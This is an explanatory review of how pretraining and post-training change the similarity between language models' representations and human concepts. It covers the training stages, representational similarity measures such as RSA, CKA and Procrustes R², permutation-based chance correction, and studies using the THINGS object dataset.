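# How pretraining and post-training change the similarity between AI models' representations and human concepts

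## What is being asked, and how a language model is trained

A concept is a way of grouping things, and two minds can group the same things differently. Someone who sorts animals by ancestry will put a penguin with a chicken, because both are birds, while someone who sorts them by how they live may put it with a whale, because both swim in the sea. They can disagree without either being wrong about the facts. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked people questions of this kind in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* and found a great deal of disagreement.

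Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, group things too. They compute which piece of text is likely to come next, and to do this they turn words into numbers that place some things close together and others far apart. Developers train a model in two phases. In pretraining, they adjust it to predict an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. In post-training, they adjust it further, often by rewarding its outputs, so that it follows instructions, pleases the people who rate it or solves problems. The question is whether each phase brings the model's groupings closer to human concepts or moves them further away.

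Training could plausibly make a model's representations more or less similar to human concepts. The text people write reflects their concepts, so training on it should pull a model toward them. A reward for correct answers doesn't reflect human concepts in this way, and might leave the model free to group things in whatever way produces the most correct answers. But rewarding answers that human raters like could make the model's groupings more human.

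The answer matters to researchers who try to read a model's internal states, for instance to find out whether it is deceiving its users. They use human words to describe what they find, and those descriptions will mislead them wherever the model's categories differ from what the words mean.

### Representations, concepts and why people differ

A model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each of its several dozen layers then computes an internal state, a long list of numbers, for every token position. The state at one position can draw on the states at earlier ones. A representation, in the main sense, is the pattern of numbers inside the model that stands for a given input. In the usual example, given in *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026), "cat" and "dog" get similar numbers because they appear in similar contexts, while "democracy" gets quite different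 ones. The numbers also depend on the surrounding sentence. The word "bank" starts with the same numbers whether the sentence is about a river or a deposit, but by the last layer the numbers for the two uses are very different.

"Representation" also has a second sense. Researchers can ask a model many questions about penguins, without examining its internals, and use the answers to draw a map that places things the model judges similar close together. Psychologists often study people this way, since they can only measure people's concepts indirectly. The map is also a representation, but researchers infer it from answers, and it need not match the model's internal numbers. A claim about "the model's representations" is hard to assess without knowing which kind it concerns.

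Fields disagree about what "representation" means, even when it refers only to internal states. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews its meanings in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science. Under the loosest definition, which is common in machine learning, an internal state represents anything it carries information about. By that standard, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Stricter definitions require that the information be in a format the rest of the system could use, or that the system actually uses it.

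Concepts are no easier to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes them as the building blocks of thoughts, used in categorization, inference and decision-making, and reviews a long dispute over whether they are mental representations, abilities or abstract objects. The abilities view is the most convenient for comparing people with machines. On that view, having the concept of a cat means being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. In keeping with this view, a workable definition of a concept is a way of grouping things that a person or a model uses to judge, predict or act.

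Some technical definitions would settle, without any evidence, whether models have concepts that people don't understand. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) defines a concept as a hidden variable whose values each correspond to an attribute people can interpret, such as tense or sentiment, which rules out such concepts by definition. At the other extreme, *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) counts as a "machine concept" any property that some function of the machine computes, even the firing of a single neuron, which makes alien concepts trivially common. Requiring that the model use the grouping for something avoids both results.

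It also leaves room for concepts that no person has. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke has argued that humans may never acquire some concepts because of their intellectual limits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who think concepts are mental representations can accept this too, because a type of representation could exist even if no mind has yet had an instance of it. So the idea of a machine concept with no human counterpart is coherent, and whether any exist is an empirical question.

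A conceptual ontology is the set of concepts by which a person or model divides up the world, together with the relations among them. The relations matter as much as the concepts. Both people in the penguin dispute have the concepts of a bird and a sea animal, but they differ in which one they weigh more heavily when they compare a penguin with something else.

Marti and colleagues asked 1,799 Americans to compare animals or politicians and estimated that at least ten to thirty variants of even a common noun's meaning exist in the population. Two people picked at random were as likely to disagree about a typical comparison as to agree. Participants who saw the same question twice gave the same answer 88 percent of the time, so carelessness does not explain the disagreement. Most also overestimated how many others would agree with them. Meanings differ partly because of training. Philosophers,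 for example, apply the word "knowledge" differently from other people. Expertise has a similar effect, which *Avoiding Conflict*, a review of how speakers coordinate, connects to the division of labor, since it leaves people with uneven knowledge of what the words in each domain cover. People also have different experiences, and two people can draw different lessons from the same event.

There are therefore many sets of human concepts to compare a model with. A model could match the average of many people without resembling any of them, or match one group closely and another badly.

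### What each stage of training tells the model

Pretraining supplies by far the most text. According to Barolo, this text usually comes from web pages, along with computer code, digitized books, scientific papers and Wikipedia, and totals trillions of tokens. At every position in the text, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its computations, to give the actual next token a higher probability. People wrote the great majority of the text. Many sentences in it are easier to continue correctly if something inside the model treats penguins as birds, and others if it treats them as sea animals, though nobody labels penguins as birds for the model.

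The result is a base model, a model that has only been pretrained. It continues text but does not reliably respond to it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, gives the example of a user who types "What is the capital of France?" and gets back "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are common on the web. Some developers then add extra rounds of training, including one on longer documents. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a fully open family of models, treats these rounds as part of making the base model.

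All training after pretraining is called post-training, and it produces a post-trained model. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts paired with good answers, as examples of how to reply, and train the model to predict the answers using the same next-token objective as before. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, annotators wrote roughly 13,000 of these demonstrations. Lambert reports that stronger models now write most of the answers, and that a good set has about a million examples. Such answers draw on human text indirectly, through a model that learned from it. If that model categorizes some things oddly, training on its answers may pass the oddity on.

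Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses comparisons. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, typically a language model adapted to output a single number, to score the preferred answer above the rejected one. The language model then writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty that keeps the model from straying too far from its starting point. This training signal reduces human judgment to one score for a whole answer. It gives the model no text to imitate, and it covers only what the raters could read. The reward model is also an imperfect substitute for the raters, and Lambert warns that pushing too hard on its score eventually makes the answers less useful. AI raters now supply many of the comparisons, although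 the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on the same kind of judgment without a separate reward model. Developers take pairs of preferred and rejected answers and adjust the model so that the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. They measure the change in each answer's probability against a frozen copy of the model from the start of this training. In standard DPO, the answers come from an earlier version of the model or from other models, whereas RLHF scores answers the model has just produced.

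In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the model's result without human judgment. In one of Lambert's examples, the model must find the sum of all prime numbers below 20, and the reward is 1 if its final answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. For computer code, the program runs tests that the code must pass. These checks ignore the working, so a method that no person would recognize earns the same reward as a familiar one if both give the right answer. People still choose the problems and write the checks, and the model normally starts this stage with what it learned in pretraining. But the reward contains no human text or human opinion of the answer, and it doesn't favor the human way of dividing up the problem. Developers also make hundreds or thousands of passes over the same data in RLVR, compared with one or two in SFT.

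The stages do not always come in this order. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes the standard sequence of SFT, DPO and then RLVR for the instruction-following version of Olmo 3. DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that made RLVR popular, alternated between fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning. Several more recent recipes train multiple specialist models and then train one final model to match them. This complicates the evidence, because comparing a base model with its finished post-trained version measures the combined effect of several signals, which range from full of human judgment to free of it. The comparison cannot by itself show which signal caused the effect. The Olmo 3 family is useful here because it includes a variant that goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

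Researchers disagree about how deeply post-training changes a model. Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that post-training mostly teaches it which format and style to use. Lambert thinks the growth of reinforcement learning has made that view outdated. Post-training took only about 5 percent of the computing used for DeepSeek R1, and developers have since greatly increased the amount they devote to it. If Zhou and colleagues are right, post-training should change a model's answers much more than its internal states, which is a reason to consider the two separately.

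### Four claims about sharing a concept

Someone who reports that a model "has" a human concept may mean that the model contains the concept, arranges its concepts as people do, uses the concept when it acts, or answers as people do. Some of these can be true of a model while others are false, as the penguin example shows.

A model contains the concept of a bird only if its internal states hold information that separates birds from other animals, in a form that a simple procedure can pick out. Researchers look for this information with a probe, a small classifier trained on those states. A successful probe shows only that the information is available. As Baker and colleagues point out, a state can hold the right information in a convenient format and still have no effect on anything the system does.

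Arrangement concerns the ontology as a whole. Suppose that probes find both "bird" and "sea animal" in a model, but the numbers for the penguin are closer to those for the whale than to those for the chicken. The model contains both human concepts, but its arrangement doesn't match the judgment of people who chose the chicken. A test of arrangement compares only the similarities between items, so it works even for systems as different as a brain and a computer program. Like a probe, though, it doesn't show whether a system uses what the test finds, so two systems may arrange animals identically even if only one of them uses the arrangement.

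Whether a model uses what its internal states represent is a question of cause and effect. Suppose a user asks whether penguins lay eggs, and the model says yes. It may have answered yes because its internal states marked the penguin as a bird, or because the pretraining text contained so many sentences about penguin eggs that the category of birds played no part. Since the answer is the same either way, a researcher has to intervene to tell the two apart, for example by altering the part of the internal state that marks the penguin as a bird and checking whether the answer changes. Neuroscientists apply the same standard to brains. Baker and colleagues cite the finding that damage to one brain region impairs face recognition but spares other visual abilities, as evidence that the region really represents faces.

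Answering as people answer is the easiest of the four to observe, but it is the weakest evidence for the others. A model might choose the chicken only because "penguin" and "bird" often occur together in its training text, without having a grouping that would extend to an unfamiliar animal. A model can also have the human grouping and still answer differently. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) uses a distinction from the psychology of judgment between encoding, in which a model takes information into its internal states, and readout, in which those states produce an answer. For example, a model could have the concept of a bird and represent penguins as similar to chickens. If its raters liked surprising comparisons, RLHF could teach it to answer "whale" without changing that representation.

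Every training signal described above, from the next token to the check on a sum, is based on the model's outputs rather than the arrangement of its internal states. Training changes those states only as far as doing so improves the outputs. If a model answers differently after post-training, its answers alone are therefore not enough to tell whether it has acquired different concepts.

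## How similarity to human concepts is measured

To find out whether training moved a model toward human concepts, researchers need to score their similarity before and after training. The survey *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) describes such comparisons in a common form, in which a score is computed from measurements of two systems. To compare people with a language model, researchers have to decide what to measure in people, how to get comparable measurements from the model, which score to compute, and what score to expect by chance. These decisions can change how similar to people the same model appears to be.

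### The human data

Similarity judgments are the most direct evidence of how people organize concepts. Participants can rate pairs of items on a scale, but 128 objects make 8,128 pairs, and people may rate the same degree of similarity differently. In the triplet task, which needs no scale, participants either pick the odd one out of three items or choose which of two items is more like a third, called the anchor.

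Nobody has to collect all 341,376 triplets that 128 objects allow, because a researcher can fit a map to a sample of them. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, used a human map of everyday objects from the THINGS database, which other researchers had fitted to odd-one-out choices with a method called SPoSE. The method gives each object $i$ a list of non-negative numbers $x_i$. The similarity of two objects, $s_{ij}$, is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. The probability that a participant treats $i$ and $j$ as the closest pair, and so leaves out $k$, is then

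$$P(i,j \mid i,j,k) = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{ij}} + e^{s_{ik}} + e^{s_{jk}}}$$

Fitting means searching for the numbers that make the recorded choices most probable, while keeping most numbers at or near zero so that a few properties describe each object. The map combines the choices of thousands of participants, so it describes an average that few individuals may match closely.

Researchers can also record brain activity while a person looks at each item or reads its name, instead of asking questions. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes a brain region's representation by the table of distances between its activity patterns, which researchers can compare with a similar table from behavior or a computer model. But *Representational structure or task structure?* (Cai, Schuck and colleagues, 2019) found that the most common way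 of estimating these patterns adds spurious structure to the table, particularly with fMRI, a scanning method that tracks blood flow. A model could then get a lower similarity score because it doesn't match that spurious structure.

Some studies use recorded choices of every kind, not only judgments of similarity. For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled Psych-201, a dataset in which each entry is a transcript of one participant's whole session in a psychology experiment. The experiments cover gambling, memory, moral judgment, language and other topics. In one transcript, the participant has to press one key for real English words and another for invented ones, and presses the key for invented words when shown "seaplane". A model that resembles people has to give that mistake some probability. Researchers can use such data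 to measure behavioral similarity, but the data are evidence about concepts only when the choice depends on how the participant groups things.

### The model's data

If the human data form a map or a table of distances, a researcher can build a matching one for the model from its activations, the numbers that make up its internal states. Every token has its own activations at every layer, so the researcher has to decide which tokens and which layer to use. Some researchers average over all the tokens of an input, while others use only the last token. There is no standard rule for choosing the layer.

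Studdiford and colleagues avoided activations partly for this reason. They argue that there is no general method, usable across model families, for finding which parts of a model carry its knowledge of meaning. They gave each model the anchored triplet task as a written question, collected 35,000 answers per model about 128 objects, and fitted a 30-dimensional map to the answers. People and models therefore took nearly the same test, although the people had picked the odd one out and their map came from a different fitting method. When Studdiford and colleagues ran both fitting methods on the same human judgments of 77 objects, the two maps were almost identical.

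Asking a model questions can underestimate how similar a base model's concepts are to people's. The model may arrange animals just as people do but often fail to follow the instruction, so many of its answers will be close to random. A map fitted to random answers has little structure, so the model will look unlike people even if its concepts are similar.

To use recorded choices, the researcher gives the model the transcript up to the participant's response and measures the probability it assigns to that response, so the model doesn't have to answer anything. Pretraining trains models to make this kind of prediction, so the method may suit base models better than chat models, which are better suited to direct questions.

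### Scores that compare arrangements

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the layouts of two representations by comparing their tables of distances. The tutorial *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* illustrates this with Madison, Wisconsin, and São Paulo, whose layouts can be compared even though the cities differ enormously in size.

The researcher first picks a measure of distance, such as one minus the correlation between two items' lists of numbers, and computes it for every pair of items in each system. For $n$ items this gives two tables, $D_X$ and $D_Y$, each with $n(n-1)/2$ distinct entries. RSA replaces the entries with their ranks and correlates them:

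$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y) = \mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{rank}(D_X),\ \mathrm{rank}(D_Y)\big)$$

A score of 1 means both systems put all the pairs in the same order. RSA ignores the size of the gaps between ranks and weighs every pair equally. Suppose, for example, that people and a model rank the six pairs formed by four objects from most similar (1) to least similar (6) as follows.

| Pair | People | Model |
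|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 1 | 2 |
| hammer–saw | 2 | 1 |
| dog–saw | 3 | 6 |
| cat–hammer | 4 | 5 |
| dog–hammer | 5 | 4 |
| cat–saw | 6 | 3 |

The squared differences in rank add up to 22, so the rank correlation is $1 - 6 \times 22 / (6 \times 35)$, or 0.37. People and the model would still give the same answer to every odd-one-out question about these objects, even though 0.37 suggests weak agreement. In each of the four possible triplets, both leave out the only tool or the only animal. Both also pair every object with the same nearest neighbor.

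People and the model disagree about whether a dog is more like a saw or a hammer, and about whether a cat is. The odd-one-out version of the triplet task never reveals this disagreement, because every set of three objects contains a closer pair that determines the answer. The anchored version can reveal it, because it can include the question of which tool is more like the dog. People and the model disagree on four of the twelve anchored questions that these four objects allow. So the two versions, which researchers often treat as equivalent, can give different scores when a researcher simply counts matching answers.

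Which score is right depends on whether such comparisons mean anything to people. If participants have no settled view of how similar dogs and saws are, RSA mostly penalizes the model for failing to reproduce noise. Most pairs in a large, varied set of objects are like this one, in that they pair objects from different categories. But comparisons across categories can also matter a great deal, such as that between a penguin and a whale when the categories are birds and sea mammals.

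A score called mutual nearest neighbors ignores distant pairs altogether. For each item $i$, the researcher lists its $k$ nearest neighbors in each system, $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$, and computes the average share of neighbors that the two lists have in common:

$$\mathrm{mKNN}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

With $k = 1$, the four objects score a perfect 1. The score doesn't depend on how near the neighbors are or how the rest of the map is arranged. A model could place the animals next to the furniture or the food without changing its score, as long as each animal kept the same closest neighbors.

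Centered kernel alignment (CKA) keeps the information about distance that nearest neighbors discard. Let $X$ be a table with one row per item and one column per dimension, let $Y$ be the same for the other system, and subtract each column's average to get $X_c$ and $Y_c$. The linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X_c^{\top} Y_c\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X_c^{\top} X_c\rVert_F\ \lVert Y_c^{\top} Y_c\rVert_F}$$

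where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The top line measures how strongly the columns of one table vary together with the columns of the other, and the bottom line scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. The score is high when pairs of items that point in similar directions in one system also do so in the other. Rotating either set of representations or enlarging it uniformly changes nothing. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) notes that under certain conditions linear CKA is equivalent to a form of RSA. Unlike RSA on ranks, though, CKA gives more weight to directions in which the items differ a lot. A model could encode a human concept in a direction with little variation, use it constantly, and gain almost nothing in CKA.

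The main score in Studdiford and colleagues' study is R² after Procrustes alignment. The procedure moves, rotates and rescales the model's map to lay it over the human map as closely as possible, and then measures the mismatch that remains. With $y_i$ for an item's position in the human map, $\hat{y}_i$ for its position in the adjusted model map and $\bar{y}$ for the center of the human map,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert y_i - \hat{y}_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert y_i - \bar{y}\rVert^2}$$

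An R² of 0.4 means that the adjusted model map accounts for 40 percent of the variation in the human map. The measure ignores position, orientation and overall size. It is stricter than RSA in that the distances themselves have to match, not just their order. If a model represented all the human categories correctly but doubled the gap between living and non-living things relative to the other distances, its R² would fall.

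*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that nearest-neighbor measures differ from RSA and CKA in two ways: they are local rather than global, and they record only which items belong together, not how similar the items are. To separate these two differences, the paper uses a global measure that compares only which items are linked. It connects all the items in each system with the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counts the links that both systems share. For the four objects, people's tree links dog to cat, hammer to saw, and dog to saw. The model's tree has the first two links but links cat to saw instead of dog to saw, so the score is two out of three, or 0.67. The same pair of rankings scored 1 and 0.37 on the earlier measures.

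In practice, the measures often agree. Across the models that Studdiford and colleagues tested, the Procrustes, CKA and RSA scores had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with one another. But those models ranged from very poor matches to fairly good ones, and almost any sensible measure can detect a difference that large. Two training stages of one model may differ much less, so the choice of measure could matter more when comparing them.

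### Scores that do not compare arrangements

A concept probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations, tests for one human concept at a time. For a linear probe, the estimated probability that an item with activations $h$ is an animal is

$$P(\text{animal} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}}$$

where training on items that the researcher has labeled sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The score is the share of new items that the probe classifies correctly. Only new items count, because a wide enough model lets a probe succeed at anything. With 1,001 items and 1,000 dimensions, a linear probe can generally reproduce any labeling of the items perfectly, including one assigned by coin flips.

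Probes detect only concepts that someone has labeled, and they don't measure how those concepts relate to others. They are therefore useful for checking whether training removed a human concept, but of almost no use for discovering a concept that people have no word for.

For recorded choices, Binz and colleagues use the average negative log-likelihood. If the dataset contains $N$ human responses, and $p_r$ is the probability the model gave to response $r$ after reading everything that came before it in the transcript, the score is

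$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N}\log p_r$$

Lower values are better. When a response takes several tokens, $\log p_r$ is the sum of their log-probabilities. Like any measure based on answers alone, this one doesn't capture how the model arrived at those answers.

The score is also very sensitive to a model's confidence. Suppose 70 percent of people say that a penguin is more like a chicken and 30 percent say it is more like a whale. A model that gives these answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 scores 0.61, where lower is better. A second model that gives "chicken" a probability of 0.99 scores 1.39, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by treating the answers as equally likely. Yet both models favor the answer that 70 percent of people gave. A training stage that only made a model more confident could therefore look like a large move away from people. To check for this, Binz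 and colleagues also computed accuracy, the share of responses in which the model's favored answer matched the participant's. Extra confidence alone doesn't change accuracy, because the model still favors the same answer.

### What two unrelated systems would score

Two systems with nothing in common can reach a CKA score of 0.5, which sounds like substantial similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the chance level of several popular scores depends on the size of the models, and they identify two causes.

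One is width, the number of dimensions in a representation. Take $n$ items and two unrelated sets of features, each with $d$ dimensions that are independent and vary equally. In a finite sample, a column of one table and a column of the other will never be perfectly uncorrelated. The square of their accidental covariance averages $1/(n-1)$, and there are $d^2$ such pairs of columns, so the top line of the CKA formula comes to about $d^2/(n-1)$ in these units. The bottom line comes to about $d + d^2/(n-1)$. The ratio simplifies to

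$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{d}{d + n - 1}$$

With 1,001 items, the similarity score for unrelated representations is 0.09 at a width of 100 and 0.5 at a width of 1,000. A researcher who compared a small pair of models with a large pair would therefore see the score rise more than fivefold even if the models in each pair had nothing in common.

Comparisons with people have the same problem, even though human maps have few dimensions. When the two maps have different numbers of dimensions, the chance level is roughly the geometric mean of $d/(d+n-1)$ for each. A human map with 30 dimensions and a model with 4,096, compared on 128 objects, would score about 0.43 by chance. Real activations don't vary equally in all directions, which usually makes the true figure lower. The formula therefore can't serve as a correction, but it shows why a raw CKA score means little by itself.

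Width also inflates scores when the similarity is real. Gröger and colleagues prove that if two systems share a weak common signal, their measured CKA approaches 1 as width grows while the number of items stays fixed.

Width has little effect on the chance level of mutual nearest neighbors. If the two systems are unrelated, any given neighbor in one has a probability of $k/(n-1)$ of appearing among the $k$ neighbors in the other, where $n$ is the number of items. With 1,001 items and ten neighbors, the chance level is 0.01 at any width. The chance level of RSA also stays near zero in Gröger and colleagues' simulations, because a correlation can be negative as easily as positive. Procrustes scores, however, rise with width. Studdiford and colleagues mapped the same 128 objects in 30 dimensions for every model, which should keep the chance level of their R² similar across models, though not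 at zero.

The other cause is depth. Researchers often don't know which layers to compare, so they try them all and report the best match. The best of many chance scores is higher than a typical one, and deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs. Gröger and colleagues simulated models whose layers contained only independent random numbers, and the best CKA score still rose as they added layers. The same problem affects every score, including RSA and nearest neighbors. It also affects comparisons with people, although there are fewer pairs to try because a human map has no layers.

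### Correcting for chance by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues' remedy is to measure the chance level directly, by breaking the link between the two sets of data while leaving everything else about them as it was. For one human map and one layer of a model, it works like this:

1. Compute the score with the items correctly matched, so that the human entry for "dog" goes with the model's entry for "dog". Call it $s$.
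2. Shuffle the model's items, so that "dog" in the human data might now go with "saw" in the model's, and compute the score again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200.
4. Put the true score and the shuffled scores in order and find the threshold $\tau$ that chance rarely exceeds. With 200 shuffles and a 5 percent error rate, $\tau$ is the 191st of the 201 values, counting from the lowest.
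5. Rescale the true score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1: $s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right)$.
6. Compute a p-value by counting the shuffled scores that equal or exceed the true one, adding one, and dividing by the number of shuffles plus one.

A raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.52 becomes 0.17. If the researcher searched several layers for the best match, they have to repeat that search for each shuffle by applying the same shuffle to every layer, recomputing all the scores and keeping the highest. Correcting each layer separately and then taking the best would inflate the score again. When Gröger and colleagues applied the full procedure to earlier evidence that large networks converge on a shared representation, part of that evidence disappeared.

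With only four objects, every possible shuffle can be checked. There are 24 ways to assign the model's four positions to the four names, including the correct one. Eight of them keep the animals together and the tools together, and all eight give perfect agreement on the odd-one-out questions. A perfect score therefore comes up by chance a third of the time, which matches $k/(n-1)$ for one neighbor among four objects. Half of the 24 give a rank correlation of 0.37 or more. With so few objects, neither the perfect score nor the mediocre correlation is evidence that the model's representations resemble human concepts.

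Shuffling all the items tests for any relationship at all, so the test is easy to pass when the items fall into obvious categories. Given enough items, a model that distinguished only animals from tools would pass easily. Gröger and colleagues mention that grouped items call for restricted shuffles. These are useful for concepts, because shuffling only within categories shows whether the agreement extends beyond the categories themselves. It doesn't in the example, where swapping the model's dog and cat raises the rank correlation from 0.37 to 0.94, and the correct labels give a lower correlation than any of the other three ways of shuffling within the categories.

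### Comparing two stages of training

A base model and its post-trained version usually have the same width and number of layers, so the distortions that spoil comparisons between small and large models mostly cancel out. They may not cancel completely, because the chance level of CKA depends on how many directions the activations spread across, and training can change that number even when the width stays the same. Each training stage therefore needs its own shuffled baseline.

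The shared structure also lets a researcher compare layer 20 before training with layer 20 after it, which shows how training changed that layer's representation. Comparing the best layer from each stage is useful too, but it can miss such changes. If the human-like arrangement moved from layer 20 to layer 24, the best-layer score might stay the same, even though a later part of the model that takes input from layer 20 would now receive something different.

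Comparisons between training stages also have to use the same items. Studdiford and colleagues found that models matched people better on furniture and containers than on animals and food, so testing each stage on a different mix of objects could produce a difference that training didn't cause.

Holding the prompt fixed is harder, because chat models are trained with a template, special formatting that marks where the user's message begins and ends, and base models have usually seen little or none of it. Studdiford and colleagues used templates where appropriate and added the word "Answer:" after the question for base models. Each model then gets a format that suits it, but the prompt differs between the two stages as well as the training. Binz and colleagues used no template in their main results. When they also tested the instruction-following models with each model's own template, the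 models predicted human responses less well, and the drop was largest in the Qwen3 family. Even identical wording may favor one stage over the other. The safest course is to run both stages with every format and check whether the direction of the difference stays the same.

Researchers can also compare a model's representations after pretraining and after post-training directly, without using human data. This measures how much post-training changed the representations, but not whether they became more similar to human concepts. A model whose representations became more similar and one whose representations became less similar could both have a CKA of 0.9 with their own pretrained versions.

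Finally, a model's agreement with people should be judged against a ceiling, the highest agreement any model could reach given how much people disagree with each other. On the penguin question, where people split 70 to 30, a model that always gives the majority answer is right 70 percent of the time and can't do better without knowing who is being asked. Two randomly chosen people would agree only 58 percent of the time, so a model can predict people better than they predict one another. For RSA on data from individuals, researchers often estimate the ceiling by correlating each participant's table of distances with the average of everyone else's. The same gain closes more of the remaining gap when the ceiling is lower. If training raises a model's agreement with people on triplets from 60 to 65 percent, it closes half of the gap when the ceiling is 70 percent, but only a sixth when the ceiling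 is 90 percent.

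## Object concepts in people and in models

The most detailed comparisons of models with people use everyday objects, such as almonds, lizards and satellites. Much of this work relies on one large collection of human judgments, and how that collection was made affects what a match with it means.

### The human map of objects

Hebart, Dickter and colleagues (2019), in *THINGS*, systematically sampled 1,854 objects from American English nouns that are concrete and easy to picture, and collected at least 12 photographs of each. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) reports 4.7 million similarity judgments by 12,340 people, who viewed three photographs at a time online and chose the odd one out.

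The third object matters because it changes the context. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, a 2019 paper that introduced the fitting method, gives the example of a tomato and milk. People may pair them when the third object is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not when it is wine, since milk and wine are both drinks. By showing each object with many different objects, the researchers could capture many of the ways objects are alike.

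The objects form 1.06 billion possible triplets, so people judged less than half a percent of them, and the researchers used SPoSE to infer the rest. They started with more dimensions than they would need and deleted those where nearly all scores ended up close to zero. An object's score on a dimension can't be negative, so it measures how much of some property the object has. This makes the dimensions interpretable, and a researcher can name one by looking at what its highest-scoring objects have in common.

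The full data produced 66 dimensions, such as "animal-related" and "red". An earlier set of 1.46 million choices produced only 49. Some of the new dimensions came from splitting old ones, for instance by separating "plant-related" from "green". The number of dimensions therefore depends partly on the amount of data, so 66 isn't a count of the concepts people use.

The 66 dimensions predict 64 percent of the choices not used to fit them, compared with 33 percent for guessing. The ceiling is about 67 percent, an estimate that *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) traces to 1,000 triplets with 25 responses each. Yet when Hebart, Contier and colleagues showed people the same triplet twice, they made the same choice 86 percent of the time. Memory may have inflated this figure, since the repeat came only 16 to 20 triplets later, but it is close to the 88 percent that Marti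 and colleagues found. Much of what the dimensions fail to predict is probably stable disagreement between people, which an average can't capture.

### Models that take the same test

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave two models the same 4.7 million triplets. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 received the objects' names with short written definitions, and Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs. They then used the same method as for people to fit a map to each model's answers. They kept 66 dimensions per model to match the human map, so the equal number of dimensions isn't a finding.

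Most of the models' dimensions were easy to label. Both models had dimensions for animals, food, vehicles and electronics, as people do. The researchers could easily summarize 60 of GPT-3.5's dimensions and 57 of Gemini's with a single label, compared with 62 of the human ones. The method doesn't guarantee this, because fitting it to random representations gave dimensions that nobody could interpret. The few dimensions that were hard to label are weak evidence of unnamed concepts, since some human dimensions were hard to label too, and a dimension can be hard to label because it mixes several familiar properties.

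About half of GPT-3.5's dimensions (31) and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension. That is a loose standard, since at 0.4 one dimension accounts for only 16 percent of the variation in the other. The models' maps matched the human one better on categories. When the researchers assigned each of 1,112 objects to the category with the nearest average position, they got 83 percent right with GPT-3.5's map, 78 percent with Gemini's and 87 percent with the human one, compared with about 10 percent by chance.

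People's choices depended on colors and shapes, with dimensions for white, red, black, tubular and spherical things. GPT-3.5 had no such dimensions, and Gemini had some for shape but none for particular colors. The models divided objects into finer categories than people did, separating vegetables from fruit and livestock from wild animals. They also relied on fewer properties at a time. Three to eight dimensions per object were enough to reproduce nearly all of the predictive accuracy of GPT-3.5's map, compared with seven to thirteen for people. The test may explain part of these differences, since a dictionary definition of a fire engine needn't mention that it is red. Du and colleagues found that a language model's choices were closer to people's when it was given descriptions of the actual photographs.

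They also compared the maps with brain scans of four people looking at photographs of scenes. Those photographs weren't part of THINGS, so the researchers used CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to estimate where each would fall on the 66 dimensions. In an RSA comparison, GPT-3.5's map matched the brain data about 60 percent as well as the human map did, and Gemini's about 85 percent as well. The match was closest in regions that respond to faces, bodies and places. Since every estimate relied on CLIP, some of the resemblance could come from CLIP instead of the models under study, although CLIP's own map matched the brain data less well than Gemini's did.

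This study doesn't show what pretraining does, despite the phrase "emerge naturally" in its title. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision are post-trained, as are GPT-4 and the version of Llama 3.1 used in smaller comparisons. Pretraining may have produced the whole match, or post-training may have increased or reduced it. Finding out would require giving the same test to base models, as Studdiford and colleagues did in their comparison of 77 models.

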